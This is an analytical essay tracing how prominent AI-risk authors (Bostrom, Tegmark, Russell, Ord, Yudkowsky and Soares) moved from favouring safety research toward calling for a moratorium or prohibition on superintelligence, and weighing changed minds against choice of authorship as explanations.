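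MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* told supporters that the institute had become "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about governments agreeing to stop AI development for a very long time. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed 16 months later. In 2014 its authors wanted to solve alignment, and by 2023 they wanted governments to stop AI, so they certainly changed their minds about the remedy.

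### Tegmark and Russell

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised the letter that Yudkowsky would not sign. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the laboratories do not stop quickly, it asks governments to impose a moratorium. By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Tegmark, Russell and Yudkowsky's future co-author, Soares.

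The letter also gives a reason for the change. It quotes the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and says this is not happening. Tegmark had spent years getting researchers to agree to such principles, and his institute was now complaining that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race".

No laboratory paused. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected any to, and that competition had locked executives into a "race to the bottom". Someone who believes that has little reason to ask companies for voluntary restraint again.

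His next appeal was for a prohibition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates its launch to 22 October 2025, five weeks after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is one sentence long. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it:

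- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in".

By July 2026, the call for a prohibition had 71,390 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists some of the first people to sign, including Bengio, Hinton, Russell, retired admiral Mike Mullen, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

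The Statement falls between a pause and a halt. It gives conditions for resuming but does not define "broad" or "strong" or name anyone to judge whether the conditions have been met. It also leaves out enforcement, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign.

Tegmark and Russell describe the proposal in nearly opposite ways in the same press release. Tegmark says experts "want to ban" superintelligence. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and that it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction.

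Russell's description is close to the rules he expected in *Human Compatible*, except that under the Statement developers have to wait until the safety work is finished. In the book, development would continue while researchers worked out what "safe" means. Russell had already moved partway toward the Statement's position in 2023, when he signed the pause letter in March and argued for regulation before a US Senate subcommittee in July.

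Tegmark once complained about journalists who emphasised divisions, but he now divides the AI safety community into people who would race to superintelligence safely and people who would not race at all. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to one of his recent posts, summarises this division and calls it counterproductive.

### Ord and Bostrom

Ord has moved about as far as Tegmark, but his estimate of the danger has not clearly risen above the 1 in 10 he gave in *The Precipice*. He reviewed the main risks again in a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, which describes less danger from climate change and more from nuclear war. When 80,000 Hours asked him in 2025 whether the risk from AI had gone up or down, he said he wasn't sure. He called it a gift that language models learn from human writing and know a good deal about human values, but trillion-dollar companies had joined the race, and he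 expected developers to cut corners to win.

In the same interview, months before Yudkowsky and Soares published, he said that a moratorium on AI beyond human level deserved more attention. His model was human cloning, where scientists who had cloned sheep felt uneasy about cloning people, discussed it in public and agreed not to do it, without ruling it out forever. He gave such a moratorium a 5% to 10% chance of working, and thought it would probably need a frightening accident or slower progress than people expected.

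Ord thinks a moratorium is worth trying even if its chance of success is only 5% to 10%. If the risk is 10% and a moratorium would remove it, trying would lower the risk by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. He has pointed out that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. This calculation leaves out any harm from a failed attempt, which he accepts is possible. A moratorium might provoke a backlash, or leave many developers waiting just below the limit with a growing stock of chips.

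Ord's position was firmer by July 2026. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), another 80,000 Hours interview, reports that he wants a moratorium on superintelligence and an agreement between the United States and China that each can verify. He prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause ends automatically, whereas society would have to decide to lift a moratorium. The moratorium would be a halt once governments made it binding. He has not settled where to draw the line, but mentions a ceiling on capability, a limit on how much capability may rise each year, and limits on using AI for AI research.

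His median date for AI that could transform the world or take it over is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years away to more than a hundred, so he doesn't seem to have panicked about timelines either. He has mainly changed his mind about what people can agree to do. He complains that critics call verification impossible after thinking about it for less than a day. He says that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cut bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them, a solution that took years to think of.

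If Bostrom has changed his mind at all, he has moved in the other direction. In his 2026 paper, he finds that people alive today would often do best with fast development and a short pause near the end, though he does not present this as a policy.

| Author | Remedy in the book | Latest stated remedy | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Safety work that outpaces capability, with collaboration (2014) | No firm policy; a calculation that often favours a short, late pause (2026) | Toward speed, but counting only people now alive |
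| Tegmark | A research programme (2017) | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it (2025) | Strongly toward stopping |
| Russell | A new design for AI, with rules later (2019) | The same prohibition, understood as a safety requirement (2025) | Toward stopping, mainly in the order of steps |
| Ord | Research and institutions (2020) | A moratorium on superintelligence and a US–China agreement (2026) | Strongly toward stopping |
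| Yudkowsky and Soares | A halt by treaty (2025) | The same | None since the book; from research to a halt before it |

### How much does each explanation account for?

Suppose one of the other four, picked at random, had written the last book and put their latest views in it. Tegmark and Ord would have called for some kind of prohibition, Bostrom would not, and Russell could count either way, so the chance of a book calling for one would have been between 50% and 75%. None of the four called for a prohibition in their own books, while Yudkowsky and Soares did in theirs, so the full shift was from 0% to 100%. On this crude count, changed minds account for half to three-quarters of the shift, and the choice of authors accounts for the rest.

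The result is very fragile. If just one of the four authors changed sides, it would move by 25 percentage points. It also relies on statements the authors made after their books came out. By September 2025, Tegmark had publicly asked for a pause and Ord had asked people to discuss a moratorium. Changed minds among the four account for half of the shift if both statements count as calls for a prohibition, and for none of it if neither does.

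The authors did not change their minds independently either. Ough says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote to each other as members of the same online transhumanist community, and that Ord was one of the first researchers Bostrom hired. Tegmark and Russell wrote a research agenda together and signed the same letters. If one of them persuaded another, or if they all reacted to ChatGPT, their three or four changes of mind are much weaker evidence than three or four independent ones would be.

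Authorship matters more for how severe the remedy is. None of Tegmark, Russell and Ord seems to have called for airstrikes on data centres, a limit of 16 unmonitored chips or a general ban on research into more efficient AI. Ord comes closest, since he would like a ban on AI that reasons in a form people cannot read. A book by any of the three would probably have proposed a milder prohibition with easier conditions for ending it.

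The two explanations are also hard to separate, because Yudkowsky and Soares may have published last because they changed their minds. Until 2023, MIRI worked mainly on research and spoke mostly to technical audiences. It turned to the general public when it decided that governments had to stop AI. If Yudkowsky and Soares had kept their faith in research, they might never have written a popular book.

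### Would readers have accepted a halt in 2014?

Some authors may instead have wanted a halt all along but expected publishers and readers to dismiss it. A proposal to bomb data centres would have looked very odd in 2014, and it looked odd to some people even in 2023. Business Insider reported Yudkowsky's demands and called his warnings "bombastic".

Other readers reacted differently. According to MIRI, the article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, opened a meeting on AI by asking everyone present for their probability of doom. By October 2025, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had signed a call for a prohibition. People not involved in the five books have also changed their positions. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group whose scenario *AI 2027* Vice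 President JD Vance has read, now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

Yudkowsky was arguing openly for building a Friendly AI in 2014, so he was not hiding a wish for a halt. It is more plausible that Tegmark held back, because his programme depended on the cooperation of AI researchers. But there is no sign that he privately wanted a halt in 2017, and his public reasons for changing his position concern later events.

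There is little direct evidence about publishers. At least one accepted a book in 2022, Bess's *Planet in Peril*, that opposed building superintelligence without proof of its safety, so authors could publish on the subject before ChatGPT.

Public acceptance seems to have mattered mostly because it changed what the authors thought was possible. MIRI says that the reception of its warnings was one of its two main reasons for turning to policy. Yudkowsky wrote in the TIME article that he felt "a tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the industry first reacted to the danger by saying that perhaps nobody should build such a thing.
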